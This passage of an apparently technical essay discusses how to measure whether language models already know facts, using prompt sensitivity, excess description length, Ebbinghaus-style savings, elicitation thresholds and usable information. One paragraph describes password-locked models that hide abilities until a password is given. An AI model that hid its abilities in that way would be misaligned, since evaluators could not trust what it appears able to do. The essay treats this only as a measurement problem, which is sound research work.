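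Supplying the answer makes sense in a test of reading. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gives models a long text containing invented facts, such as the name of the star in the "Flasb" system, and checks whether the models can find them. A correct answer in this test is not evidence of what the weights contain.

It's hard to tell from an optimised prompt's wording how much it reveals about the answer. AutoPrompt's prompt for sporting positions looks like nonsense, apart from the words "played" and "defensive", but it supplies the right answer for 41.7% of the athletes. Running a prompt with the subject removed takes little compute and shows what answer the prompt suggests by itself.

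### Rewording questions to current models

BERT dates from 2018, and its scores don't show what current models know, but wording still affects tests of current models. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) compares many prompts for each fact on a set of models that includes newer ones. Even the best template elicits less knowledge than varied questions do. The study also finds that training models to follow instructions makes them worse at recalling facts, so a test of a chatbot may underestimate what the pretrained model behind it knows.

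*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it, which LAMA had treated as the same thing. It counts a fact as encoded if there is some context in which the model reproduces it. One of its tests gives the model the original source text up to the answer and asks it to continue. It counts a fact as known only if the model can answer however the question is phrased, and in both directions, from Burkina Faso to Ouagadougou and back. The study argues that current models' factual errors come mainly from a failure to recall facts they have encoded.

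Allowing any context makes the test for encoding very sensitive, but it brings back the problem with choosing the best of forty prompts. The source text might also give the answer away, as Cao and colleagues' paragraphs did. A useful control would be to give the same text to a comparable model whose training data ended before the fact became true.

If a model must succeed with every phrasing to count as knowing a fact, one lucky or optimised prompt isn't enough, but someone has to decide which phrasings are fair. A well-informed model would fail on "x is y citizen" by answering in grammatical English. A cost-based definition is less strict because one good prompt can be enough if it was easy to find, so the cost has to include the search. AutoPrompt's prompts for LAMA add only five tokens to the subject and the blank, but finding them took up to 1,000 labelled facts per relation.

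## Measuring how much the model learned during elicitation

The number of labels limits how much a model can have learned from them, but it may have learned far less if it already knew most of the labelled facts. For fine-tuning, Donoway and colleagues measure how much the model learned using excess description length (EDL).

The measurement starts with Alice's code, in which she sends Bob one training label at a time and both update the model after each. The total number of bits she sends is a poor measure of learning because some of them encode things that no model could predict. If the labels are the results of a thousand fair coin tosses, Alice has to send a thousand bits and the model learns nothing. *Requential Coding* raises the same objection to codes of this kind and proposes a different code, in which a teacher model picks training examples from the student model's own output and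 bits are needed only where the two models disagree.

Donoway and colleagues keep Alice's code and subtract the part that remains unpredictable:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the i-th label using the model as it was just before it trained on that label. L is the final model's test loss, the average number of bits needed to encode a new label from the same source. The second term is therefore the number of bits needed to encode n new labels using the final model. For the coin tosses both terms are 1,000 bits, so EDL is zero.

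Training often makes several passes over the same examples, but only the first counts towards the sum, because Bob then has all the labels and can keep training without further messages from Alice. Later passes affect EDL only by changing the final test loss, so two runs can have the same EDL even if one used fifty times as much computation.

### Two models with the same final loss

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3.0 bits per answer and end at 0.3. The first trains on four examples, whose labels take 3.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3 bits to encode, or 4.7 in all. Four new labels would take 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 bits to encode with the final model, so its EDL is 4.7 − 1.2 = 3.5 bits.

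The second model's loss falls steadily from 3.0 to 0.3 bits per label over 1,000 examples. Encoding the labels during training takes an average of 1.65 bits each, or 1,650 bits in total. Encoding 1,000 new labels with the trained model would take 300 bits. The difference is the model's EDL, about 1,350 bits, which is nearly 400 times that of the first model.

The second model also saw far more examples, but this doesn't explain the difference. If the first model trained on another 996 examples, each would add 0.3 bits to both terms and its EDL would still be 3.5. Alice's total would be 303.5 bits for the first model and 1,650 for the second, so comparing only the totals would give a ratio of about five.

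After training, the first model needs 2,700 fewer bits to encode the answers to the next 1,000 questions, although it absorbed only 3.5 bits. If the answers are independent of one another, nearly all of that saving must come from what the model already contained. But if the answers follow a short rule, learning that rule could produce the same saving. For example, a model that considers eleven plural endings in an invented language equally likely has to absorb only about 3.5 bits to learn which one is right. A low EDL shows that training added little, but some tasks require learning only a little, so the tester still needs a comparison model that lacks the knowledge.

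### Why the final losses have to match

A model that has barely begun to learn also has a low EDL. After 50 examples, the second model's EDL is about 3.4 bits, almost the same as the first model's, but its test loss is still 2.87.

Judged by EDL alone, the model that didn't know the capitals in the quiz would misleadingly seem to need less elicitation than the one that did. The model that knew the capitals but not the format needed about 17 bits for twenty answers. If it would need 0.15 bits for each new answer, its EDL is about 13.5 bits. The model that didn't know the capitals needed 10 bits for every answer and would need 10 for every new one, so its EDL is zero.

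An earlier measure has a safeguard against this. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, wanted to compare representations, the lists of numbers that a probe receives as input, by how much a probe would have to learn from them to solve a task. They introduced surplus description length (SDL):

SDL = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε),

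where Lᵢ is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, and ε is a loss that the user has decided counts as solving the task. The sum runs over an unlimited supply of examples, but it stops growing once the loss has fallen to ε. They also define ε sample complexity, the smallest number of examples that brings the loss down to ε. This is elicitation cost with labelled examples as the resource and a loss in place of an accuracy.

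Their experiments show what can happen without a fixed target. One task was to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: the activations of a network trained on small photographs, the raw pixels, and the compressed output of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. The code length is the total for Alice's kind of code. Lengths and losses are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

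| Representation | Loss, 60 images | Code length, 60 images | Loss, 31,936 images | Code length, 31,936 images | SDL for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 261 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 1,837 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 | more than 1,705 |

With 60 images, the autoencoder seems best on both loss and code length. With 31,936, it has the highest loss of the three, and the network trained on photographs is clearly ahead. Using SDL would have prevented the premature conclusion that the autoencoder is best. No probe had reached a loss of 0.1 after 60 images, so SDL would have shown only that each representation needed more than about 90 to 140 nats. Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal between the layers of ELMo on parts of speech. The lowest layer gave the shortest code with 461 examples,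 and the next layer up gave the shortest with 474,838.

Donoway and colleagues based EDL on SDL but replaced the target loss with the test loss the model reached. In their version of SDL, the target is the best loss any model of the same kind could achieve, which is usually unknown. EDL is never larger than this version of SDL and equals it if training finds the best model. Donoway and colleagues consider it an advantage that a tester can compute EDL from ordinary training records and any amount of data.

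But this also means a failed run gets a number like any other. If the second model stopped after 100 examples, its EDL would be about 14 bits, while its SDL with a target of 0.3 would be "more than 257". A tester who uses EDL should therefore choose the final loss in advance, train each model until it reaches that loss, and report any model that doesn't as a failure, without comparing its EDL with the others'.

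### Random labels, many concepts and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues work out EDL for several simplified learning problems. The simplest has random labels, like the coin tosses. A model that makes many passes over the data might memorise all 1,000 results, but that does not help it predict new ones. Its average EDL is at most zero. For example, if memorising makes the model confidently wrong about new tosses, so that its test loss rises to 1.2 bits per toss, EDL is 1,000 − 1,200 = −200. Donoway and colleagues prove that average EDL is not negative if no training step is expected to make the model's predictions worse.

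EDL leaves out facts that a model memorises, unless they help it with the test. If a tester teaches a model twenty invented capitals and tests it on other invented capitals, the model will have learned twenty new facts, but EDL will be close to zero, apart from anything the model learns about the format. If the test repeats the facts from training, EDL will include them. Hewitt and Liang's random tags would therefore give a positive EDL, because a word keeps its tag whenever it comes up again.

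Another toy model covers tasks with many parts. There are K separate concepts, each equally likely to come up, and the model understands a concept once it has seen one example of it. A label costs Δ bits more if the concept is new. After n examples, the share of concepts the model hasn't seen is about e^(−n/K). Alice has paid the extra Δ once for each concept seen, and the final model would pay it on the unseen share of n new labels. Subtracting gives

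EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts and a Δ of 5 bits, EDL after 10 examples is only 2.3 bits, or 0.23 per example, because the model has incurred the 5-bit loss on about ten concepts but would still encounter an unknown one nine times out of ten. After 179 examples, EDL is 267 bits, or 1.5 per example. After 1,000, the model has almost certainly seen every concept, and EDL levels off at 500 bits, or 0.5 per example. EDL per example therefore rises, peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept (179 examples here), and then falls.

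At the peak, the model has seen about 83% of the concepts. Under Donoway and colleagues' formula, total EDL accelerates only over the first K examples and has nearly levelled off by K × ln K examples, roughly the number needed to see every concept (about 460 here). This contradicts one of their propositions, which states that EDL accelerates as the number of examples approaches K × ln K.

The last toy model separates the format of an answer from its content. A model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" but take much longer to learn what should follow. Suppose the format accounts for 5 bits on the first example and none afterwards, while the content is learned slowly, as in the second model above. EDL per example falls from 5.0 bits after one example to 0.17 after sixty, then rises to about 1.36 after 1,000, so a tester who stopped at sixty would miss the rise.

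Donoway and colleagues advise avoiding this by counting only the parts of the output that contain the answer, or by teaching the format beforehand. That makes sense if the question is whether fine-tuning taught a new ability. But the total number of bits needed for elicitation includes those needed to learn the format, which made up nearly all of the knowledgeable model's 13.5 bits in the quiz on capitals.

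### What a single label can add

On average, a yes-or-no label gives at most one bit about the rule behind the data, although Donoway and colleagues claim otherwise in one passage. Their own formal treatment of EDL is consistent with this limit, since one example adds at most log₂ k bits when there are k possible labels.

A surprising label can still cost more. When Alice pays ten bits for a "yes" that only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts, EDL is ten bits if the model then makes no mistakes, but the average cost of such a label is about 0.011 bits. (The formal result also rests on two assumptions, that only one rule fits the example and that the rules are spread evenly over the labels. Both can be true only if there are exactly as many rules as labels.)

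An example also contains a question, which can provide information too. With X for the question, Y for the label and h for the rule,

I(X, Y; h) = I(X; h) + I(Y; h | X).

If someone draws the question at random, the first term is zero, and the whole example gives at most one bit on average. Now suppose that each of the 1,024 rules gives "yes" for a different one of 1,024 questions, and that a teacher who knows the right rule always picks the question for which it gives "yes". A learner who knows how she chooses can identify the rule from the question alone. The label then takes no bits to encode, so EDL is zero, although the learner has gained ten bits. EDL counts only the bits needed to encode labels, so it may miss information that a tester supplies by picking examples by hand. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs include the questions, so they do not have this gap.

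A few bits can also bring large gains without any training. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model refines its response to a problem by generating ten yes-or-no questions that a stronger model answers. On eight benchmarks in maths, science and code, this closed between 23% and 72% of the performance gap between the two models. Each problem needs its own ten bits, though, so a thousand problems take 10,000 bits. The stronger model may also be supplying knowledge that the small one lacks.

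### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

*Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses EDL to distinguish elicitation from teaching in real models. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

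In their theoretical paper, Donoway and colleagues preview experimental results on how EDL per label token changes as the training set grows. It falls from the start in elicitation, but first rises in teaching. They report this pattern for Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a smaller model called TinyStories-1B.

The two invented models behave in the same way:

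| Training examples | First model, EDL per example | Second model, EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 bits | 0.003 bits |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 1.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.00035 | 0.135 |

The first model learns nearly everything from its first few examples, so adding more only lowers its average EDL per example. The second model learns at a steady rate, but the early labels add little to EDL because training on them barely improves the model on new questions. Once it has finished learning, its EDL per example falls too. A tester whose smallest training set had 1,000 examples would therefore see a fall in both columns, so she has to start with very small sets to tell the models apart.

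The pattern can also mislead her when a task is easy to learn. A model that learns a new plural ending from one example shows the same early fall as a model that already knew it. Donoway and colleagues' results cover arithmetic and reasoning, which need much more than one short rule. A rise in EDL per example is probably better evidence of teaching than an early fall is of elicitation.

Their strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which they taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, before measuring EDL on the target task. The model then needed only elicitation for a task it would otherwise have had to be taught. EDL per example no longer rose with the size of the training set, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, they did not have to guess from the model's behaviour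 whether it was latent. In a separate control, randomly shuffling the labels reduced EDL almost to zero, so the amount of training alone does not produce a high EDL.

### Bits per trained parameter

Donoway and colleagues also divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters. Methods such as LoRA do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning when this ratio passes a threshold, which is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and more than 1 for teaching. An adapter with 10,000 trainable parameters would therefore start to fall behind after absorbing about 100 to 1,000 bits in elicitation, or more than 10,000 in teaching.

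Two other measurements help interpret these figures. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, find that adapters store a couple of bits per trainable parameter, though this figure depends less on the number of parameters than one might expect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The threshold for teaching is of the same order of magnitude, so an adapter that has to learn something new may run out of capacity.

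The adapter's limited capacity can hardly explain the threshold for elicitation, which is 20 to 200 times lower than two bits per parameter. Perhaps a few bits are enough to specify which ability to use, but the adapter needs many parameters to activate it at the right places in the network. Donoway and colleagues argue that the thresholds differ because elicitation and teaching require different amounts of information, and they leave the theoretical basis for the difference as an open question.

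The ratio also allows a rough estimate of how much information elicitation takes. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that closing 95% of the performance gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, 1,000 parameters correspond to 10 to 100 bits, and 10,000 parameters correspond to 100 to 1,000 bits. These estimates combine results from separate experiments, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. They are still far higher than the few bits that, according to *Bits That Count*, are often enough to unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. Closing the last part of the gap may therefore take much more information than closing the first.

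### How the training method affects EDL

EDL depends on the training algorithm, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone trains the first model with a learning rate so low that its loss falls steadily from 3.0 to 0.3 over 100 examples. Its EDL rises from 3.5 bits to about 135, even though the model knew just as much before training.

Batching has a similar effect. Most training runs process several examples before each update, and Alice has to encode the whole batch with the model as it was before that update. With batches of 32, she would need 3.0 bits for each of the first 32 labels when using the first model, even if it could have learned the format from three examples. Its EDL would be at least 32 × (3.0 − 0.3), or about 86 bits. A tester checking whether a few bits are enough has to use very small batches, at least at the start.

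Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same algorithm for every model in a comparison. But a learning rate that suits one model may be too low for another, which would then appear to have learned more than it needed to. Since elicitation cost is a minimum, it seems better to try several settings on each model and report the lowest EDL that reaches the target loss. Whitney and colleagues, whose measure has the same weakness, suggest combining a set of algorithms.

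Chance also affects EDL most when elicitation takes few examples. EDL depends on which examples a run draws and in what order, and the relative uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. An EDL of 3.5 bits from four examples could easily have been 2 or 6 bits with four others. Repeating such a small run with new samples and averaging the results is easy, and Donoway and colleagues advise reporting the variation as well.

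Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning, in which each example has a label for Alice to send. They say that extending EDL to reinforcement learning, which Morris and colleagues used for their thirteen-parameter update, needs further work.

They also stress that EDL measures improvement in prediction, whatever produced it, and not knowledge in any philosophical sense. A model that understood a subject thoroughly and showed it from the first question would have an EDL close to zero, while one that learned only how often each answer occurs would have a positive EDL. In the invented test of footballers' positions, where 40% are midfielders and four other positions have 15% each, a model that began by treating all five as equally likely would need 2.32 bits per answer. Learning the frequencies would reduce that to 2.17, and the improvement would count towards EDL as information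 absorbed, although the model had learned nothing about any player.

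## Setting the threshold

Suppose a tester finds that her model answers held-out questions after twenty examples and that a comparison model fails them. She still has to decide whether twenty examples is few enough to say the model already knew the answers. She could publish all her measurements without setting a threshold. She could compare the number of examples with what a model that didn't know the answers would need, or with the amount of information in the facts. If elicitation and teaching require very different numbers of examples, with nothing in between, she could put the threshold in the gap. Or she could set it according to the purpose of the test.

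### Publishing the whole curve

Vergara-Browne and colleagues publish their curves of program length against score and set no threshold. The best argument for leaving it out is that two models' curves can cross. Suppose model A scores 60% at maths with a program of 1,000 bits and 70% with a million, while model B scores 30% and 90%. A looks better informed at a threshold of 1,000 bits, but B does at a million. A reader who sees the result at only one threshold can't tell that the ranking reverses at the other.

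But a curve doesn't determine whether the model knows something. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the superficial alignment hypothesis still requires a "relatively small" program and "relatively high" performance, and they label it informal for that reason. Leaving readers to decide what counts as small or high is reasonable in a scientific paper, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether to rely on a model.

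### Ebbinghaus and the effort of relearning

Psychologists have graded knowledge by effort since the nineteenth century. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), describes how ideas fade gradually, returning "more rarely and in paler colors" until a person can recall them only partly and with difficulty. A recall test misses most of this because its result is yes or no. Roediger (1985) repeats Ebbinghaus's example of someone who learns a poem by heart and cannot recall it half a year later, however hard she tries. If she relearns it faster than she first learned it, some trace of it probably survived.

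Ebbinghaus called the reduction in effort savings:

savings = (L − Lₜ) / L.

L is the time or number of repetitions needed to learn the material to a set standard, and Lₜ is the amount needed to relearn it after an interval t. If relearning takes half as long, savings are 50%. Ebbinghaus found savings of 33.7% after 24 hours for lists of nonsense syllables.

Ebbinghaus also went through six lists of sixteen syllables a fixed number of times and learned them fully the next day. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2023) reanalyses the results. New lists took him 1,270 seconds to learn, or about 32 repetitions. After 8, 16 and 24 repetitions the day before, he needed 1,167, 1,078 and 975 seconds, savings of 8%, 15% and 23%. He probably couldn't have recited all the lists after so few repetitions, even on the first day. Relearning time fell steadily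 as the earlier repetitions increased, with no jump at the point where he could first have recited the lists.

For a language model, L can be the cost for a control model that lacks the knowledge, and Lₜ the cost for the model under test. Take the rules for naming chemical compounds. The tested model names 90% of unfamiliar compounds correctly after 20 examples, and the control model needs 2,000 examples to do as well. Savings are

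(2,000 − 20) / 2,000 = 99%.

This explains why 20 examples is a small number here. If the task were forming plurals in an invented language with one rule, the control model might need 20 examples too, and savings would be zero. A threshold of 20 examples would not distinguish the two cases.

Dividing Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of the information in a model by the task's complexity without the model would give savings in bits.

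A saving of 99% doesn't mean that the model already had 99% of the knowledge. Murre and Chessa show when such a reading would be correct. Suppose memory strength grows in proportion to study time, at a rate ν, and a share f(t) of it survives the interval. The surviving strength plus the strength added by relearning must equal the original strength:

νL = νL × f(t) + νLₜ, so (L − Lₜ) / L = f(t).

If learning is linear, savings equal the share retained, however strong the original memory was. If it isn't, savings can still show which of two memories is stronger, but the size of the difference has no clear meaning. The assumption of linearity seems sound for Ebbinghaus. Murre and Chessa predicted his relearning times from the 33.7% figure without fitting anything to them, and accounted for 99.75% of the variation. Language models often learn a lot from their first few examples and little from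 later ones, so it is safer to use their savings only to rank memories by strength.

Two of the old complaints about Ebbinghaus's method also apply to models. People get better at learning nonsense syllables with practice, so he practised for a long time before his experiments. The tester can similarly teach both models the answer format first, so that the control doesn't use half of its 2,000 examples learning it. Scores were also unreliable when the standard was one perfect recitation, and lowering the standard to 80% or 50% makes them more reliable.

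Savings also don't reflect the absolute number of examples needed. A model that needs 20,000 examples where the control needs two million has savings of 99% too, but few people would call 20,000 examples a small amount of training.

### How the choice of control changes the verdict

The tester has to choose the control model, and her choice can change the result completely. Suppose she counts the naming rules as known if savings are at least 95%:

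| Control model | Examples it needs | Savings | Known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 500,000 | 99.996% | Yes |
| Trained on English text with no chemistry | 2,000 | 99% | Yes |
| Trained on general chemistry, but not on naming | 100 | 80% | No |

The tested model needs 20 examples in every row. Savings include everything it learned about English if the control has random weights, and everything it learned about chemistry if the second control is used. Only the third control isolates the naming rules, so it is the right one for a claim about those rules. It is also the hardest to make, because chemistry textbooks are full of compound names. If the third control's training text accidentally included a few pages on naming and it needed only 25 examples, savings would drop to 20%.

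Savings on held-out questions are useless for facts that don't follow from one another. A control model can't learn that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso from any number of other capitals, so L is infinite and savings are 100% whether the tested model needed twenty examples or a million. To get a meaningful figure, the tester has to do as Ebbinghaus did and teach both models the facts themselves, then compare how long each takes to learn them.

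### Comparing the cost with the information in the facts

For independent facts, a calculation can replace the control model. An ignorant model needs about 714 bits to reach 95% accuracy on a thousand balanced yes-or-no facts. If an elicitation procedure carries 100 bits about the answers, the savings are (714 − 100) / 714, or 86%. Because the 714 bits depend only on the facts and the target accuracy, nobody can inflate the savings by picking a weak control.

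The calculation sets a ceiling of 714 bits on the threshold, because a procedure that carries that many or more might have supplied everything itself. Needing slightly fewer bits is hardly a sign of knowledge, since a model that needed 713 may have contributed only one. The tester still has to decide what share must come from the model. Nobody knows how many bits a model without the knowledge would need for naming compounds, or for anything else that follows rules.

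### Medical terms that a model half knew

The experiment on medical terms comes close to a direct test of savings in a language model. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned a Llama model on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology and their identifiers, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. Before training, the model's most likely answer was correct for only 22 terms. They also asked for each identifier 50 times, sampling words at random in proportion to the probabilities the model gave them, and counted a term as latent if at least one answer was correct.

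Luck explains few of these hits. The percentages in the study imply that roughly 60 terms were latent, whereas a model that picked identifiers at random from the ontology's 18,961 terms would find the right one within 50 attempts for only about two of the 800.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then trained the model for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. In each epoch the model saw every pair in five different wordings. They recorded the first epoch after which it gave the correct identifier:

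| Correct answers in 50 attempts before training | Average epochs to learn | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | – |
| 1 to 4 | 3.4 | 70% |
| 5 or more | 1.0 | 91% |

The last column shows the savings calculated with Ebbinghaus's formula, using the terms in the first row in place of a control model. Latent terms as a whole took 2.9 epochs, a saving of 75%. The true difference is probably larger, because many of the other terms remained unlearned after 20 epochs. (One of the study's figures gives final accuracies of 98.4% for latent terms and 69.7% for the rest, while the discussion gives 100% and 60%.) The model learned latent terms fastest in the second epoch, when it acquired 21.1% of them, and the other terms fastest in the fourth, when it acquired 9.7%.

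The latent terms might have been the common ones, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a statistical model that included how often each term and identifier appeared in medical papers and how many disease annotations used the term. At any given point in training, a latent term was still about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next as a comparable term that wasn't latent. (Their abstract gives 2.6 and their table 2.72.) They call latency the strongest predictor, but that depends on the units. The ratio for annotations was 2.42 per standard deviation, so a term two standard deviations above the average in annotations would be nearly six times as likely to be learned next as a comparable term at the average.

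These results support the idea that knowing is a matter of degree. How often the model produced the right identifier before training predicted how much training it would need, even among terms it usually got wrong. The evidence is fairly limited at the top of the scale, since the averages imply that only about a dozen terms were in the group with five or more correct answers. The comparison between that group and the middle one also didn't control for how common the terms were.

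The terms in the first row were not all equally unknown either. If the model gives the right identifier for a term 1% of the time, there is a 60% chance that all 50 attempts will miss it. With 500 attempts, nearly every term like this would have counted as latent. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi needed a threshold to sort the terms, and theirs depended on how many attempts they were willing to make.

All 800 pairs were in the training data, so the model could learn even those it knew nothing about. For a second set of terms, from the Gene Ontology, which classifies the functions of genes, the researchers trained the model on 400 pairs and withheld another 400. The model initially got 379 of the withheld identifiers wrong. At some point in training it gave the correct one for 22 of these, mostly among the 40 or so that were latent. It failed to produce at least 18 of the latent identifiers at any point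 in training. Someone who judged by the withheld terms would count these as unknown, although the model had produced each of them at least once before training.

Extra training can also hide facts. Of 43 Gene Ontology identifiers that the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at least once during training, and these errors were much more common among terms left out of the training data. A tester should therefore check the model at every stage, since a model that passes after three epochs may fail after twenty.

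### Looking for a natural gap

If eliciting a skill always took fewer than 100 bits and teaching one always took more than 10,000, any threshold between those numbers would give the same results. *Bits That Count* provides encouraging evidence of such a gap. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and Donoway and colleagues could turn a teaching task into an elicitation task by teaching the underlying skill first.

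The gap between elicitation and teaching may reflect which cases the researchers chose. Donoway and colleagues sort their results into these two categories, and none of the results in their theoretical paper comes from a model that had half learned a skill. The abstract of *Bits That Count* says EDL characterises the "predominant" learning mechanism, which leaves room for training runs that do some of both. A better test would be to teach multiplication to several copies of a model, stopping at 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the usual training, and then measure how much information each copy needs for the target task. If the amounts fell into two clusters, the gap would be real, whereas an even spread would mean it came from the choice of cases.

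Intermediate cases exist. Some of the medical terms took about one epoch to learn, some took three or four, and many took more than ten. From about the fourth epoch to the tenth, the model was still learning both latent and other terms. Codex is another example. It learned programming faster because it started from a language model, but it still needed billions of tokens of code. Performance doesn't jump with the number of trained parameters either. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* fits a smooth curve to the relationship between the two, though this describes progress on a given task and can't rule out a gap between tasks. The paper's abstract describes the relationship only as "a potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

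An initial rise in EDL per example, which Donoway and colleagues treat as the sign of teaching, can't provide a cut-off either, because it misses short rules that a model learns from one example. Purely taught skills may also be hard to find in practice. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* says that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pretraining.

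A gap might still exist for particular kinds of knowledge. But until someone measures the half-known cases, the tester should describe any threshold between the extremes as a choice.

### Letting the purpose decide

Suppose a model needs fine-tuning on 500 examples before it shows a skill. For a hospital deciding whether its doctors can rely on the model for that skill, the skill might as well be absent, because the doctors will only type questions. Someone who fears that the skill could do harm will count it as present, because a determined person can collect 500 examples.

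The case for this approach is that people can investigate how many examples an attacker could get, what the computation would cost, and whether it would be cheaper to learn the skill from a textbook, whereas they can't investigate whether 500 is "really" a small number.

One objection is that the same model then knows the skill when one person asks and not when another does, which would be an odd thing to say about a person's knowledge of history. The tester can avoid this by reporting that the skill can be elicited with 500 examples, without using the word "knows". That is enough for decisions about using or restricting a model. It doesn't show whether the skill came from pretraining, and savings against a well-matched control are more informative about that.

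### Is every threshold arbitrary?

If the threshold is 1,000 examples, a skill that takes 999 to elicit counts as known and one that takes 1,001 doesn't, though nothing important changes in the model between the two. Someone could repeat this argument for every neighbouring pair of numbers and conclude that the distinction between known and unknown has no basis.

Philosophers have long discussed this kind of argument about heaps and baldness. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet some men are plainly bald and others plainly aren't. A vague concept can have clear cases without a sharp boundary. If one question-and-answer pair makes a model recite two hundred capitals it was never given, every reasonable threshold will count them as known. If a model needs a billion words of text about a language before it can speak it, no reasonable threshold will count the language as known.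 The tester can set two limits, counting whatever takes less than the lower one to elicit as known, whatever takes more than the upper one as unknown, and anything in between as undecided. Those limits are vague as well, but moving either slightly changes the verdict only on cases already close to it.

This reply works only when people agree on the scale and disagree about where to draw the line. Training thirteen parameters by reinforcement learning is an extremely light intervention when measured in parameters but a heavy one when measured in samples. For the chemical names, changing the control model reduced the savings from above 99.99% to 80%. A vague boundary doesn't explain either difference. A case is clear only if the verdict stays the same when the unit and control change, or if the purpose of the test determines which unit and control to use.

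A tester can also compare terms instead of setting a threshold. If a model learns the identifier for "ataxia" in one epoch and the identifier for a rare syndrome in ten, she can say that it knows "ataxia" better than the syndrome.

### What a failed attempt shows

Elicitation cost is the minimum over all permitted procedures, so one successful procedure sets an upper bound on it. If twenty examples work, the cost is at most twenty, and no later experiment can raise that bound. Even a thousand failures don't set a lower bound, because there are always more prompts and training methods to try, and one of them might work at a lower cost.

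Hofstätter and colleagues deliberately train models whose hidden abilities appear only when someone supplies a password. If the password were eight random letters, it would carry about 38 bits, so by prompt length the ability would be very cheap to elicit. Someone who didn't know the password might have to try 200 billion combinations. She could fail for years with prompts while the cheap procedure existed all along. (Fine-tuning might get around the password, which is one reason to try more than one kind of procedure.)

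In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study, the model failed to learn more than a quarter of the medical terms. They tried only one learning rate and batch size, so this result applies only to that training set-up. They mention earlier work suggesting that training for up to 100 epochs might bring nearly complete learning.

When the cost is above the threshold, the tester should record the fact as "not shown to be known" and be ready to change that verdict. If she has tried several different procedures, their failure can make it unlikely that any procedure has a cost below the threshold, especially if the same procedures succeeded on a model known to hide the facts. But failures can't rule out such a procedure, whereas a single success proves that one exists.

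Savings lack this asymmetry, so they are riskier to report than a plain cost. The control model's 2,000 examples are also an upper bound. If someone later trains it with 400, savings fall from 99% to 95%, and with 40 they fall to 50%. A tester who tunes the procedure more carefully for her own model than for the control will overstate what her model knew, so she should put as much effort into teaching the control as into eliciting the answers.

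## Facts that are stored or used but costly to report

Suppose a developer encrypts a thousand yes-or-no answers with a 128-bit key and stores the result in some of a model's spare parameters. Anyone with the key can read the answers quickly, but without it the stored data looks random. Does the model know the answers?

The answers are easy to elicit if difficulty is measured in bits. They carry 1,000 bits of information and the key only 128, so at least 872 bits must have come from the model. But the number of attempts needed without the key is infeasible, because someone might have to try 2^128 keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a trillion keys a second, this would take about 800 million times the age of the universe.

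The number of labelled examples needed depends on whether the tester can search through the keys. Each known answer rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 150 known answers would almost certainly leave only the right one, but the tester would still have to try the keys to find it. If the cipher is sound, fine-tuning the model on 500 of the answers would leave it at chance on the other 500.

Task complexity, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues use it, counts the bits in a program but not the work of finding it. A program containing the key is short whether its author received the key or spent years searching for it. A tester should therefore report the cost of finding a procedure separately from the cost of using it.

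It seems odd to say that the model knows the encrypted answers. A courier who carries a sealed letter doesn't know its contents. But we can't explain why with a measure of information that ignores computation.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar case, in which encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computation would reveal them. To describe what a real codebreaker can learn, Xu and colleagues limit the predictors she may use to some class V, which might contain only linear probes or only programs that finish within an hour.

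Let X be the input and Y what she wants to predict. The lowest average loss she can reach with X is

H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log₂ f(y | x)], over all predictors f in V,

and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss she can reach without it. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the predictors may approach without reaching. The class V must include predictors that ignore the input, so that having the input can never make the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

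Shannon's measure obeys the data processing inequality. For any computation t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

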